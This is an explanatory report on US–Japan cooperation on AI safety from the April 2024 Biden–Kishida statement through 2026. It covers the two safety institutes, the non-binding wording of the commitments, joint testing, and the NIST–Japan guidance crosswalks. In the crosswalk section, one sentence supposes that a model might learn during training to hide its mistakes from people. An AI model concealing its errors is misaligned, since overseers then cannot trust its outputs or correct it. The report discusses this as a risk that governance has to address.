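# The April 2024 Kishida–Biden statement "Global Partners for the Future" and US–Japan cooperation on AI safety

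## What the two governments published on 10 April 2024

On 10 April 2024 the US president, Joe Biden, and the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, met at the White House and issued a joint statement titled "Global Partners for the Future". Their governments published a longer fact sheet the same day, listing planned joint activities. Most of both documents concerns the two countries' decades-old military alliance and its expansion into space, technology, climate policy and diplomacy. A small part concerns artificial intelligence, and even less concerns AI safety, the work of finding out what harm AI systems can do and how to prevent it.

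### The visit and the place of AI in it

Kishida visited the United States from 8 to 14 April. In *Washington Welcomes Prime Minister Kishida*, Smith and McClean (2024) describe this as a formal state visit, the first in nine years, with a state dinner, a speech to Congress and a trip to North Carolina to showcase Japanese factories. They report that "over 70 deliverables" was the standard phrase around Washington. They pick out a handful of highlights from the two documents, none of them on AI safety. The one on AI is about money, specifically Microsoft's plan to invest $2.9 billion in Japan and research partnerships between universities.

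The joint statement, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *United States-Japan Joint Leaders' Statement*, is eleven pages long. It covers missile defence, a Japanese astronaut on the Moon, offshore wind, North Korea, Gaza, Haiti and student exchanges, among other subjects. The Office of the Federal Register entered it in the official US record as *Joint Statement by President Biden and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida of Japan* (2024) and indexed it under about fifty subjects, one of which combines AI with "other emerging technologies". Safety is a small part of what the statement says about AI. The leaders also mention AI in connection with fighter pilot training, Microsoft's investment, scientific computing at two national laboratories and $110 million of university research.

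The talks lasted about 85 minutes. The summary of them by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Japan-United States of America Relations* (2024), mentions AI once, alongside semiconductors and quantum technology, as a field in which the two countries want to stay competitive. It does not mention AI safety or the institutes. The leaders may still have raised the subject, since summaries leave things out, but it seems more likely that officials had settled the AI safety wording beforehand. Jiji Press, in *AI・半導体で連携強化 日米首脳、共同文書明記へ* (2024), had reported on 31 March that the governments would issue a joint statement and a related document setting out the cooperation in detail. That related document became the fact sheet, which contains nearly all the detail on AI safety.

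### The institutes and the Hiroshima AI Process in April 2024

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies how to test AI systems for dangerous or unreliable behaviour. Both countries had set one up shortly before April 2024.

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the Department of Commerce that develops measurements and standards. NIST announced the institute in November 2023, the news site MeriTalk reported, to carry out duties that Biden had given the department in an executive order on AI. Three months later, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as its first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. The department's release, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, said the institute "will be established"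 at NIST. A summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, *NIST Introduces the Leaders of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), lists its tasks as developing guidelines, evaluating models and pursuing research, alongside a consortium of outside organisations. Raimondo later added five more senior people, including Mark Latonero for international engagement. The institute was still small in January 2025, when the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) put its staff at about 30, with a target of around 80.

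The Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) was eight weeks old on the day of the summit. Kishida had announced the plan in December 2023, and Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) reported the opening on 14 February in *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024). The Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government-funded body, hosted the institute. Its director was Akiko Murakami, who had worked at IBM Japan's laboratories and then at an insurance company. METI listed nine ministries and offices and four agencies as taking part. The institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) lists ten ministries and offices and five agencies. The difference seems to come from counting two units of the Cabinet Secretariat separately and adding RIKEN, a large national research institute.

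The Japan AISI involved so many ministries because it is a coordinating body. It surveys the field, examines ways of evaluating AI systems, drafts standards and guides for the government, and gathers knowledge from industry and universities. In a January 2025 overview, it describes itself as "not an R&D organization", and most of its secretariat came on loan from companies and ministries. The US AISI, by contrast, had instructions to evaluate models and do research itself.

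At the February launch, METI had also named the US and British institutes as partners for work on the standards and methods of safety evaluation. Japan had therefore already set out to do much of what the two governments promised in April.

The Hiroshima AI Process predates both institutes. The G7, a group of large advanced economies that includes both countries, began it in May 2023 during Japan's presidency. In October 2023 the members agreed on international guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code is voluntary and has eleven points, according to Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024*. A wider policy framework followed in December. By the time of the summit, the G7 had finished its main texts but still had to persuade more governments and companies to adopt them.

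### The AI safety promises side by side

In the joint statement's one sentence on AI safety, the leaders say they are "committed to" advancing the Hiroshima AI Process and "strengthening collaboration between the national AI Safety Institutes". They do not explain what the institutes would collaborate on.

The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024), which the two governments drafted together, covers the subject in six sentences across two paragraphs. The table lists the promises from both documents side by side, with two neighbouring items on research and chips for comparison.

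| Promise | Document | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Advance the Hiroshima AI Process | Both | "committed to" |
| Strengthen collaboration between the two institutes | Joint statement | "committed to" |
| Support each other in establishing the institutes | Fact sheet | "plan to" |
| Collaborate on standards, methods and evaluations for AI safety | Fact sheet | "committed to future collaboration" |
| Compare Japanese and American guidance on AI risk | Fact sheet | "currently underway" |
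| Reduce the risks of AI-generated content | Fact sheet | "pledge to cooperate" |
| Label official content and detect AI-generated content | Fact sheet | "commit to", where "possible and appropriate" |
| $110 million of university AI research | Both | "applaud" (joint statement), "welcome" (fact sheet) |
| A joint agenda for semiconductor technology | Joint statement | "intend to" |

In the fact sheet, the two governments plan to advance the Hiroshima AI Process by "expanding support from partner governments and AI actors". "Support" is vague in English, but in the provisional Japanese version, *ファクトシート：岸田総理大臣の国賓待遇での米国公式訪問* (2024), Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs uses 賛同, which means endorsement. The aim was to get more governments and companies to back the G7 texts.

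The promise of mutual support in "establishing" the institutes looks odd because both already existed, at least on paper. In the Japanese version, the two countries recognise the establishment of the institutes and intend to support one another, which fits the facts of April 2024 better.

The central phrase in the AI safety passage is "interoperable standards, methods, and evaluations for AI safety". An evaluation here is a test of an AI system, for example of whether it gives dangerous instructions when a user asks for them. Two countries' evaluations are interoperable if each country can understand and use the other's results, which does not require common rules. McKenzie (2024), in *US and Japan Deepen S&T Collaborations During State Visit*, summarized the plan as "shared standards for the responsible development of AI". This goes further than the governments did, since they left each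 country its own standards and committed to future work on making them compatible.

The comparison of guidance is called a crosswalk, a table that shows which parts of one document correspond to which parts of another. It covered Japan's AI Guidelines for Business and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, both voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. The crosswalk was the most concrete item in the AI safety passages, but it was more a report on work in progress than a promise. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, the work had been going on since January 2024, before the institute opened. The first part came out on 30 April.

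The pledge on AI-generated content has no counterpart in the joint statement. It covers text, images, sound and video that AI has produced or altered. The governments describe two approaches. The first is to authenticate and label official material, so that the public can check, for example, that a video of a minister came from the ministry. The second is to detect material that AI has made or manipulated. Both governments also "plan to" do technical research and develop standards for this, separately and together.

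### What the verbs commit anyone to

Neither document is a treaty. The governments open the fact sheet by describing its contents as "political understandings" and plans for further cooperation. The term in the Japanese translation is 政治的見解, which is closer to "political views" and, if anything, weaker.

The choice of verbs follows a drafting convention. In a submission to the UN's International Law Commission, the United States said it reserves "shall", "agree" and "entry into force" for texts that create legal rights or obligations. The U.S. State Department's older *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* advises American negotiators to use "should", "intend to" or "expect to" in other texts, and to avoid "will" because in American usage it can be binding. The AI safety passages follow this advice throughout. The drafting is a little looser elsewhere, as in the joint statement, where the leaders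 "will convene" a forum on the defence industry. In the fact sheet, the two countries "concur" on fighting online harassment, where ordinary English would use "agree".

The verbs differ in strength. "Applaud" and "welcome" express approval of what others are doing, and the $110 million came from others, mostly American technology companies and a group of Japanese firms. "Intend to" and "plan to" describe a government's current intentions. "Committed to" is the strongest expression in the AI safety passages, but a government that drops such a commitment breaks no law, though it may embarrass itself and annoy an ally. The words after the verb also matter. The commitment to "future collaboration" has no starting date, and the commitment to label official content applies only as far as each government finds it possible and appropriate.

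The verbs alone do not settle whether the statement is legally binding. An undated US State Department memorandum, *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character*, gives most importance to what the parties intended, as shown by their language, and treats the title as secondary. US rules on reporting agreements to Congress add a test of precision. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), vague undertakings with no objective way to judge performance, such as a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system", are not normally international agreements. "Strengthening collaboration" between two institutes seems no more precise.

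The documents can still matter without being legally binding. The same rules cite the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the East–West accord on borders and human rights, as an example of a text with political or moral weight but no legal force. The non-binding form also suits most of what the institutes had in mind, because officials can exchange test methods, compare guidance and attend each other's meetings without a treaty, and they can start at once. According to the United States, however, cooperation that has to divide up intellectual property, or oblige each side to pay part of the costs, generally needs a binding text. A jointly funded testing centre would therefore probably have required a further agreement.

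US law requires the government to send Congress non-binding texts that could significantly affect foreign policy. The Code of Federal Regulations usually exempts records of the general outcomes of meetings between senior officials if the government publishes them within 30 days. The White House published both documents on 10 April, so they very likely fell under the exemption.

The AI safety passages contain no budget, deadline or duty to report against which they could be measured, although the White House fact sheet is quite specific in other places. A working group on ship repair was to meet by June 2024, and Japan was to launch two satellites carrying American defence equipment by March 2026. The two countries planned to contribute to undersea cables in the Pacific, including $16 million for Tuvalu and Micronesia, and to report publicly every year on progress in floating offshore wind.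 For the forum on the defence industry, the joint statement provides for progress updates to the foreign and defence ministers.

The difference is excusable because ship repair and satellites were established business, while one of the AI institutes was eight weeks old and the other had had a director for about two months. Officials may not have known enough to set a date for any of the AI work except the crosswalk, though they did not set a date for the crosswalk either. Still, without a joint progress report, anyone checking on the AI safety promises has to rely on what the two institutes and their parent agencies chose to publish afterwards.

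## Cooperation between the two AI safety institutes

In April 2024 the two governments committed to "future collaboration" on standards, methods and evaluations, but did not specify what it would involve. In practice, such work means agreeing on what to measure, running the same test on the same model, comparing the results, and taking the methods that work to an international standards body.

### What the work involves

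Countries define AI safety differently, which makes it difficult to agree on what to measure. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the Japan AISI counts fairness, privacy, security and transparency as parts of AI safety, and notes that the United States has widened the scope to include national security. An institute concerned with fairness might test whether a model ranks job applicants differently by sex, while one concerned with national security might test whether the model can write code for a cyberattack. Even if both institutes did careful work, nobody could usefully compare their results.

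Even when the two institutes agree on what to test, small differences in how they test it can change the result. Suppose each institute sends the same model 200 dangerous requests of its own choosing. The American institute counts 20 harmful answers (10%) and the Japanese institute counts 28 (14%). The standard error of the difference is about 3.2 percentage points, so the 4-point gap could easily be due to chance. It could also come from scoring, if one institute counted vague answers as harmful, or from language, since a model that refuses a request in English may answer it in Japanese. To identify the cause, the institutes would have to use the same requests and scoring rules and exchange the model's answers.

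In September 2025 the Japan AI Safety Institute released an evaluation tool with its source code and test data, which lets others run the same tests. The tool implements the institute's two guides, one on what to evaluate and one on red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The institute expects the tool to make its approach more concrete in technical exchanges with institutes abroad.

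The main international forum for AI standards is SC 42, a joint committee of the standards organisations ISO and IEC. The Japan AISI took part in its 2025 meetings in India and Australia and helps to run the Japanese national committee that contributes to it. SC 42's current work includes standards for testing AI, including red teaming, and a framework for checking whether AI systems meet set requirements. An international standard can reach companies everywhere through contracts and certification, unlike a method shared only by two institutes.

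### The UK–US memorandum of 1 April 2024

Nine days before the Kishida–Biden summit, the United States made a more detailed promise to the United Kingdom. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the British and American institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including its methods, infrastructure and processes, and to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also planned to collaborate on technical research, explore staff exchanges, and share information across all their activities as far as laws and contracts allowed.

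In the US–Japan documents, the governments also cover evaluation methods but promise no joint test, staff exchange or information sharing. The British text is more precise, because anyone can check whether two institutes have tested a model together, whereas almost any meeting would count as "future collaboration". It is no more forceful, though, since the partners only "intend to" take these steps and give no date for the joint test.

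Japan was probably not ready to promise more. Its AI Safety Institute (AISI) was still new and mainly a coordinating body, whereas the British government led the testing itself, and the UK institute had about 100 people by January 2025, according to the Japan AISI. In their memorandum, the UK and the US also committed to developing similar collaborations with other countries. The April promise to Japan looks like an early and much more limited version of such a collaboration.

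### Meetings and joint tests

On 16 April 2024, within a week of the summit, the Japan AISI joined the directors of the US and UK institutes for a panel discussion at Stanford University, and the countries also exchanged views. In May it took part in a round table at the AI Seoul Summit with the US, the UK, the EU, Canada, Germany and others. Ten days later it joined the US director on an online panel at a technology conference in Singapore. The Japan AI Safety Institute also mentions discussions with the United States, without a date or subject, alongside discussions with the EU and four other countries.

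These contacts helped people get to know each other, but panels and round tables do not produce evaluations. The clearest bilateral result of 2024 was the crosswalk of AI guidance, which did not involve testing a model.

The two institutes took part in joint testing through a larger group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (2026), dates the meeting to 20–21 November. The Japan AISI's overview gives 10–11 November, which is probably a mistake, since the institute posted the network's mission statement on 20 November.

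In the network's joint tests, several institutes evaluate the same model and compare their results. The Japan AISI counts these tests among its international activities. It posted an article on joint testing on 11 February 2025, during the AI summit in Paris, and evaluation reports on the second and third exercises on 18 July. The exercises follow the steps that "interoperable evaluations" would require. However, they are network exercises, so their results are little evidence of how well the American and Japanese institutes work as a pair.

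The two institutes do not appear to have published a joint evaluation without other partners. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reproduces the Japan AISI's list of international activities from November 2024 to October 2026, which includes no such evaluation. The list has only eight entries, so it certainly omits calls and working meetings. But since it includes a blog article, it would very likely have included a joint evaluation with the United States.

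### The pledge on AI-generated content

There is even less evidence that the two countries have worked together on the promise to label official material and detect AI-generated content. Japan has continued to work on detection at home. By January 2025 the Japan AISI had assigned its technology team to collect information on synthetic content and disinformation. In June 2026 the government included support for detection technology in a draft revision of its national AI plan, as Japan Herald reported in *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. False information is also one of eight subjects in JAI-Trust, a Japan AISI project to build benchmarks, or standard tests, for the safety and security of generative AI.

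All of this work is national, and none of it concerns labelling official material. The Japan AISI's list of international activities has no entry on either half of the pledge, and the two governments' next technology agreement does not cover AI-generated content.

### The Technology Prosperity Deal

In 2025 the US government renamed the US AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), while the Japanese institute kept its name. On 28 October 2025 the two governments redefined the institutes' partnership in the Technology Prosperity Deal, which also covers quantum technology, telecommunications, medicines, fusion and space. Japan's science and technology minister, Kimi Onoda, signed it in Tokyo with Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

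In the text, which Japan's Cabinet Office published as *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, the governments describe "advancing and refocusing" the partnership. The institutes' shared mission is now to promote AI innovation "by fostering a secure and trustworthy AI ecosystem". They are to work towards best practices in metrology, the science of measurement, and in developing industry standards. They should also improve understanding of advanced models and of AI in particular sectors, "to drive continued AI adoption". In the passage on AI, the word "safety" occurs only in the Japanese institute's name.

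The White House was blunter in *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025). It omitted the word "advancing" and announced only that the deal would "refocus" the partnership on "metrology and standards innovation", in the same bullet point as coordinated AI exports.

| Subject | UK–US memorandum, April 2024 | US–Japan documents, April 2024 | Technology Prosperity Deal, October 2025 |
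|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | AI safety | AI safety | AI innovation in a "secure and trustworthy" ecosystem |
| Evaluation | Shared methods, infrastructure and processes | Interoperable methods and evaluations | Best practices in metrology, better understanding of advanced models |
| Joint test | At least one | None promised | None promised |
| Standards | International standards for safety testing, with other governments | Interoperable standards for AI safety | Industry standards |
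| Staff exchanges | To explore | None promised | None promised |

The deal is no more binding than the documents of April 2024. The governments state that it creates no legally binding rights or obligations and commits neither of them to spend money. Either can end it by written notice. If they then can't agree on an end date, the cooperation stops 180 days after the notice arrives, though neither side has to do anything under the deal in the meantime.

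### Developments in 2026

The Japanese government expanded its institute's role after signing the deal. In December 2025 it adopted its first AI Basic Plan and called for more staff at the Japan AISI to ease public concern about AI (Adnkronos, *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI*, 2025). It revised the plan seven months later. *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (Jiji Press, 2026) links the revision to the threat of AI-assisted cyberattacks and the launch of Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic.

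Japan's cabinet adopted the second plan on 14 July 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026). In the full text, the government says it wants the Japan AISI to evaluate the most capable AI models to deter threats to national security. It also wants the institute to collect and share information on vulnerabilities and incidents internationally, write guidelines that cover agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and help draft international rules and standards. Testing advanced models for security threats is safety work by almost any definition, and it goes well beyond the institute's original coordinating role.

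The institute has done some of this testing itself. Nihon Jiji Shimbun cites its evaluation of how well models develop attack code. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public), averaged 2.80 points out of 16, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. The institute judged the open-weight model's ability "limited".

The Japan AISI has sought help from American companies as well as foreign governments. It concluded a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, the day after the Technology Prosperity Deal, and another with OpenAI on 29 May 2026. Developers decide who may examine their models before release, so they may be more useful partners than CAISI for some kinds of testing. These agreements are in some tension with the second AI Basic Plan, in which the government wants to avoid excessive dependence on any one country or company. In the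 Technology Prosperity Deal, however, it supports "a Japan and U.S.-led AI technology ecosystem".

The two governments reviewed the deal in October 2026. Kratsios met Onoda's successor, Toshiharu Furukawa, in Kyoto on 4 October, and the US State Department released a joint statement on progress the next day, according to IANS in *US, Japan deepen technology partnership* (2026). The statement refers to AI as "super intelligence", a term that usually means AI far more capable than people, but which the Trump administration uses for AI in general. President Trump introduced the term because he dislikes the word AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

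The governments committed to what IANS called "enhanced dialogue" on AI and to working towards best practices for industry standards. They also agreed to promote trusted AI and a "pro-innovation" regulatory environment across the Indo-Pacific. The United States reaffirmed its $20 million commitment from the 2025 APEC summit, and Japan said it intended to match that amount. A new field of cooperation, "physical SI", combines Japanese robotics and industrial data with American AI models.

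IANS mentions neither institute, but a news agency may well leave out such a detail, so the omission proves little. The work on standards is more telling, because the two governments intended to work towards best practices in October 2025 and still intended to a year later. Under the same heading of progress, they reported finished steps in other areas, such as an information-sharing platform between their drug regulators and a first list of essential pharmaceutical ingredients for a supply-chain study.

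Japan's work with South Korea in the same week is easier to follow. On 8 and 9 October 2026, the two countries' institutes held their first joint technical workshop, with 30 researchers and engineers. On the first day, the Koreans presented their policy research and model evaluations, and the Japanese presented trials in health care and robotics, along with work on data and on checking AI systems against requirements. On the second day, which was about testing, the Japanese explained JAI-Trust, the Koreans described red teaming with inputs other than text, and both sides discussed how to evaluate models across languages and cultures.

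Nihon Jiji Shimbun describes this workshop as the first time the Japan AISI brought researchers and engineers together with a single foreign institute to compare methods. The site infers this from the institute's list of activities, which may omit earlier meetings with the Americans. The workshop did not lead to a joint test either, and the institutes announced no plan for the next step. Still, the Japan AISI published its date, headcount and agenda, which is more than it has published about any technical meeting with CAISI alone.

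Security has meanwhile become a larger part of the wider AI relationship. In November 2026, Japan, the United States, Britain and seven other countries signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and infrastructure in AI supply chains, with China in mind, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026). The declaration is about keeping technology away from hostile governments and does not directly affect how the institutes test models.

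### A retreat from safety, or the same work under another name?

The 2025 change may mean that the United States gave up on AI safety and persuaded Japan to go along, or that the institutes kept measuring AI systems as before but described the work in terms that suited the new administration.

The wording supports the idea of a retreat. The purpose of the cooperation was safety in April 2024, but in October 2025 it was innovation and adoption, with security and trust as means to them. The change matters because an institute's purpose affects what it chooses to measure. An institute with a mission to promote adoption has reason to measure the error rate of a hospital's diagnostic tool. It has less reason to find out how much a model helps someone plan an attack, which matters mainly to people worried about harm.

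The institutes' actions are weaker evidence of a retreat. The Japan AISI's list has no bilateral evaluation with the Americans either before or after October 2025, so it does not show a decline. Safety testing grew in Japan, and the United States still had some interest in AI risk. The Japan AISI describes the US scope as having widened to include national security. In September 2026 the White House announced a dialogue with China on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com.

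The first argument for continuity is that evaluation is a form of measurement, which is NIST's ordinary work. "Improving understanding" of advanced models could include tests for dangerous abilities. The new wording also suited work that Japan was already doing. In January 2025 the Japan AI Safety Institute was already calling AI safety "an essential requirement" for an environment that encourages innovation, and in March 2025, seven months before the deal, it began its trials in particular sectors. Washington probably did not have to press Japan hard to accept wording so close to its own.

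But if the partnership itself has continued, the two institutes should have produced something together since October 2025, such as a common test, a shared dataset or a joint proposal to SC 42. The Japan AISI's list has four entries after the deal: separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, an international conference in Hiroshima, and the workshop with South Korea. CAISI may have sent people to Hiroshima, but none of the four is a joint project with it. It is therefore fair to say that the Japan AISI has continued its own work, but the evidence that the two institutes have kept working together on measurement consists almost entirely of stated intentions.

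## Matching American and Japanese AI guidance, and the Hiroshima AI Process

The crosswalk of AI guidance is the clearest exception to this pattern of stated intentions, because the two institutes finished it, producing two tables. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, a public list of comparisons with its framework, dates the first table, on terminology, to 29 April 2024 and the second, on concepts, to 17 September 2024. *Japan*, from the legal information service DataGuidance, dates the Japanese publication of the second table to ten days later.

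Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, one of the two documents, had not been officially published when Biden and Kishida met on 10 April. The Japanese ministries released the first version on 19 April, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025). Officials must therefore have started from a draft, and they finished the first table only ten days after the final text came out.

### The two guidance documents

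NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is meant for organisations of any size or sector. The first part lists the characteristics of a trustworthy AI system, such as safety, reliability, privacy and fairness. The second part sets out four functions an organisation should carry out to address risk: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

For example, a hospital might buy a system for reading X-rays. Under Govern, it decides who is responsible for the system and how much risk it will accept. Under Map, it works out where doctors will use the system, on which patients, and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests how often the system misses a fracture. Under Manage, it decides which problems to fix first and what to do if errors increase. Govern applies throughout, while the other three functions apply to a particular system at a particular stage. NIST divides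 each function into numbered subcategories, such as Measure 2.7, and offers practical suggestions in a companion called the Playbook.

The Japanese document is structured differently. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and METI built it from three older sets of guidance. The current edition, *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), sets out ten common principles. Each business should carry out seven of these itself: human-centric AI, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security, transparency and accountability. Businesses should pursue the other three together with the rest of society: education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. The ministries also give advice for three roles: developers, who build AI systems; providers, who turn them into products and services; and business users, such as the hospital, who work with them.

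Like the NIST framework, the Guidelines are voluntary, but they probably matter more in Japan than that suggests. The law firm One Asia Lawyers (2026) notes that effectively only one of the 28 articles in Japan's 2025 AI Act addresses companies, and that the Act has no penalties. The Guidelines and a separate set of government principles cover what the law leaves out.

NIST arranges its guidance by activity, while the Japanese ministries arrange theirs by principle and role. Because the two structures don't match, the institutes compared the documents' vocabulary first.

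### Crosswalk 1: the same words with different meanings

Some of the American and Japanese definitions in NIST's *Crosswalk 1* nearly match. For example, both define a robust system as one that maintains its performance under a variety of conditions.

Safety is harder to match. NIST uses a definition from an international standard, under which a safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. The Japanese definition concerns the conduct of businesses, which should not harm the lives, bodies or property of the people involved with AI. If a warehouse robot swerves into a walkway during normal work and narrowly misses an employee, it is unsafe under the American definition because it endangered someone, but the Japanese definition does not clearly cover the incident because nobody was harmed. The Japanese definition also omits the environment,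 although the Guidelines address it, along with harm to people's minds, in their more detailed text on safety.

In another respect, the Japanese concept of safety is wider. The ministries include accuracy, reliability and robustness under safety, while NIST treats them as a separate characteristic. A shop's chatbot that gives customers the wrong opening hours has a safety problem under the Japanese classification, but a validity and reliability problem under the American one. An American and a Japanese official who agreed to "evaluate safety" could therefore choose quite different tests.

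The Guidelines have no definition at all for several of NIST's terms:

| Term | NIST's meaning | What the Guidelines offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for its intended use | Advice to keep systems verifiable where necessary and technically possible |
| Explainability | An account of the mechanisms by which a system works | Advice to find out what explanation people need and provide it |
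| Interpretability | The meaning of a system's output, given its purpose | The same advice as for explainability |
| Privacy | Norms and practices that protect autonomy, identity and dignity | A principle of privacy protection, without a definition |
| Resilience | The ability to withstand unexpected events and fail gracefully | A focus on security, and a warning that vulnerabilities will remain |

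The ministries cover some subjects without defining them. Privacy, for example, is one of their ten principles. But NIST's distinctions can matter in practice. When a bank's system rejects a loan application, an explanation in NIST's sense covers how the model arrived at its score, and an interpretation covers what the score means for the applicant. A contract that promises "explainability" under the Guidelines does not specify which of these the bank will get.

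NIST, in turn, does not define the Japanese principles of human-centric AI, AI literacy, fair competition and innovation. The last two are goals of industrial policy, so their absence from a framework for managing risk is unsurprising.

### Crosswalk 2: 39 topics

The four columns of the second table, NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, list topics from NIST's Playbook, the NIST subcategories that the Playbook links to each topic, the sections of the Guidelines that Japan identified as covering it, and remarks on similarities and differences.

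The table's topics all come from the American side, so it shows where the Guidelines address NIST's concerns. Fair competition and innovation, two of the ten Japanese principles, have no row of their own. A table built around those principles would have shown more gaps on the American side.

Of the 39 topics, 33 carry the remark "No differences noted". For the other six, the institutes recorded a difference:

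| Topic | Emphasis in the NIST framework | Emphasis in the Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | The risk of attack, plus red teaming | The risk of attack |
| Deployment | Regular monitoring | Regular monitoring, plus incentives to report problems |
| Decommissioning | Procedures and responsibilities for shutting a system down safely | Information for the people affected after use ends |
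| Diversity and interdisciplinarity | Diverse people in risk work, plus expertise from several disciplines | Diverse people in risk work |
| Drift (changes in a system or its data over time) | The risk of drift, plus regular monitoring to catch it | The risk of drift |
| Pre-trained models | Monitoring for many kinds of problem, and controls on outside suppliers | Security in more detail, including the removal of poisoned data or models |

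NIST asks for something extra on three of the topics (attacks, diversity and drift). The Guidelines clearly go further only on deployment. On the remaining two topics, the documents emphasize different parts of the same task.

### One company and the row on adversarial attacks

A bank in Ohio might ask a Tokyo firm that sells a customer service chatbot whether the firm manages risk in line with the NIST framework. The firm, which has followed the Guidelines for two years, could look up "Adversarial" in the second crosswalk.

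The firm finds Govern 4.1, Manage 4.1 and Measure 2.7 on the American side. On the Japanese side it finds two passages from the appendices, one for providers on handling vulnerabilities and one for business users on security measures. As a provider, it can show the bank its existing records of vulnerabilities and repairs. It still lacks red teaming, which NIST also emphasises, according to the remark in the last column. Before answering the bank, the firm should therefore have people deliberately attack the chatbot, for example by trying to make it reveal another customer's balance, and record the results.

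This could save the firm some days of reading. But the row contains nothing on how many attacks to try, how skilled the attackers should be or what failure rate is acceptable. The bank will have to settle these points with the firm.

The row would be less useful if the firm had trained the model itself, because it cites no passage for developers. The Guidelines do give developers their own security duties, including keeping up with new methods of attack. The firm might also wrongly conclude that Japan has no official advice on red teaming, because the crosswalk covers only the Guidelines and not the Japan AISI's separate guide to the subject.

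### How much weight the mapping can bear

The institutes explain in a footnote that "No differences noted" means they identified no major conceptual differences, and that differences may still exist. The count of 33 out of 39 therefore does not establish 85% agreement.

The first crosswalk shows why the footnote is necessary. In April 2024 the institutes recorded different definitions of safety and found no Japanese definition of privacy, explainability, interpretability, validation or resilience. In September they noted no differences for any of the topics that cover these terms. Most likely, they asked in the second table only whether both documents deal with a subject in a broadly similar way. They also wrote "No differences noted" for testing and evaluation, although elsewhere in the same table they had recorded a difference on red teaming, which is a form of testing.

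Some of the matches are themselves doubtful. "Risky emergent behavior" roughly means dangerous behaviour that nobody planned. The only Japanese passage listed for it is the principle on security, which in the 2026 edition is meant to stop unauthorised manipulation from altering or halting an AI system. But emergent behaviour can arise without an attacker. A model might learn during training to hide its mistakes, and perfect protection against intruders would not prevent that. The principle on safety would have been a better match, at least in the current edition, where the ministries ask businesses to keep AI under human control in view of "unintended AI behaviors".

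At a March 2026 meeting of METI's own expert group, a speaker also criticized the security principle for going no further than "reasonable measures" for the current state of technology. Because AI can keep running without human involvement, the speaker suggested naming concrete measures such as sandboxing, which confines a system to a closed environment. That month, the ministries kept the general wording in the main text but added a reference to new technical guidelines on AI security.

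The row on "Secure and Resilient" is even stranger, because it lists the principle on education and literacy. In the first crosswalk, the institutes had correctly placed security under the security principle. The reason may be the word "resilience", which the ministries use in the current text on education to mean people's ability to cope with risks, but a plain mistake is just as likely. Some of the appendix passages in the same row cover security measures for developers and providers, so a company can still find the right advice there, but the reference to the main text leads it to staff training.

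NIST cautions that listing a crosswalk does not imply that it endorses the other document, or that either document fully covers the other. It requires a crosswalk to reflect NIST's own framework accurately, but this does not guarantee that the Japanese references are accurate. The mapping works well enough as an index for finding relevant passages, but it is poor evidence that a company complying with one document also complies with the other. It does not compare any tests, so it falls far short of the "interoperable" evaluations in the fact sheet.

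### Revisions since 2024

Since the first crosswalk, MIC and METI have revised the Guidelines three times, in November 2024, March 2025 and March 2026. The 2026 edition adds definitions of AI agents and of physical AI, which senses its surroundings and acts in them without human intervention. Neither is a topic in the crosswalk.

The vocabulary of the Japanese Guidelines has moved a little closer to NIST's. The institutes noted in the first crosswalk that the Guidelines did not divide bias into categories. The 2026 edition sets out NIST's three categories (systemic, statistical and computational, and human) in one footnote and covers NIST's distinction between transparency, explainability and interpretability in another. The crosswalk may have contributed to this, but the ministries had meant to align the Guidelines with foreign texts from the beginning. MIC and METI already listed the NIST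 framework among those texts in an outline of the April 2024 version.

The NIST framework is still at version 1.0. NIST added a profile on generative AI in July 2024, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, and a concept note on critical infrastructure in April 2026. It is also revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

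This revision could create differences that did not exist in 2024. In the Guidelines, the ministries still ask businesses to counter disinformation, ensure diversity and inclusion, and consider AI's effect on the global environment. The institutes noted no differences on environmental impact in 2024. Whether one emerges depends on how broadly NIST interprets its instructions, because a framework can cover data centres' electricity use without mentioning the climate.

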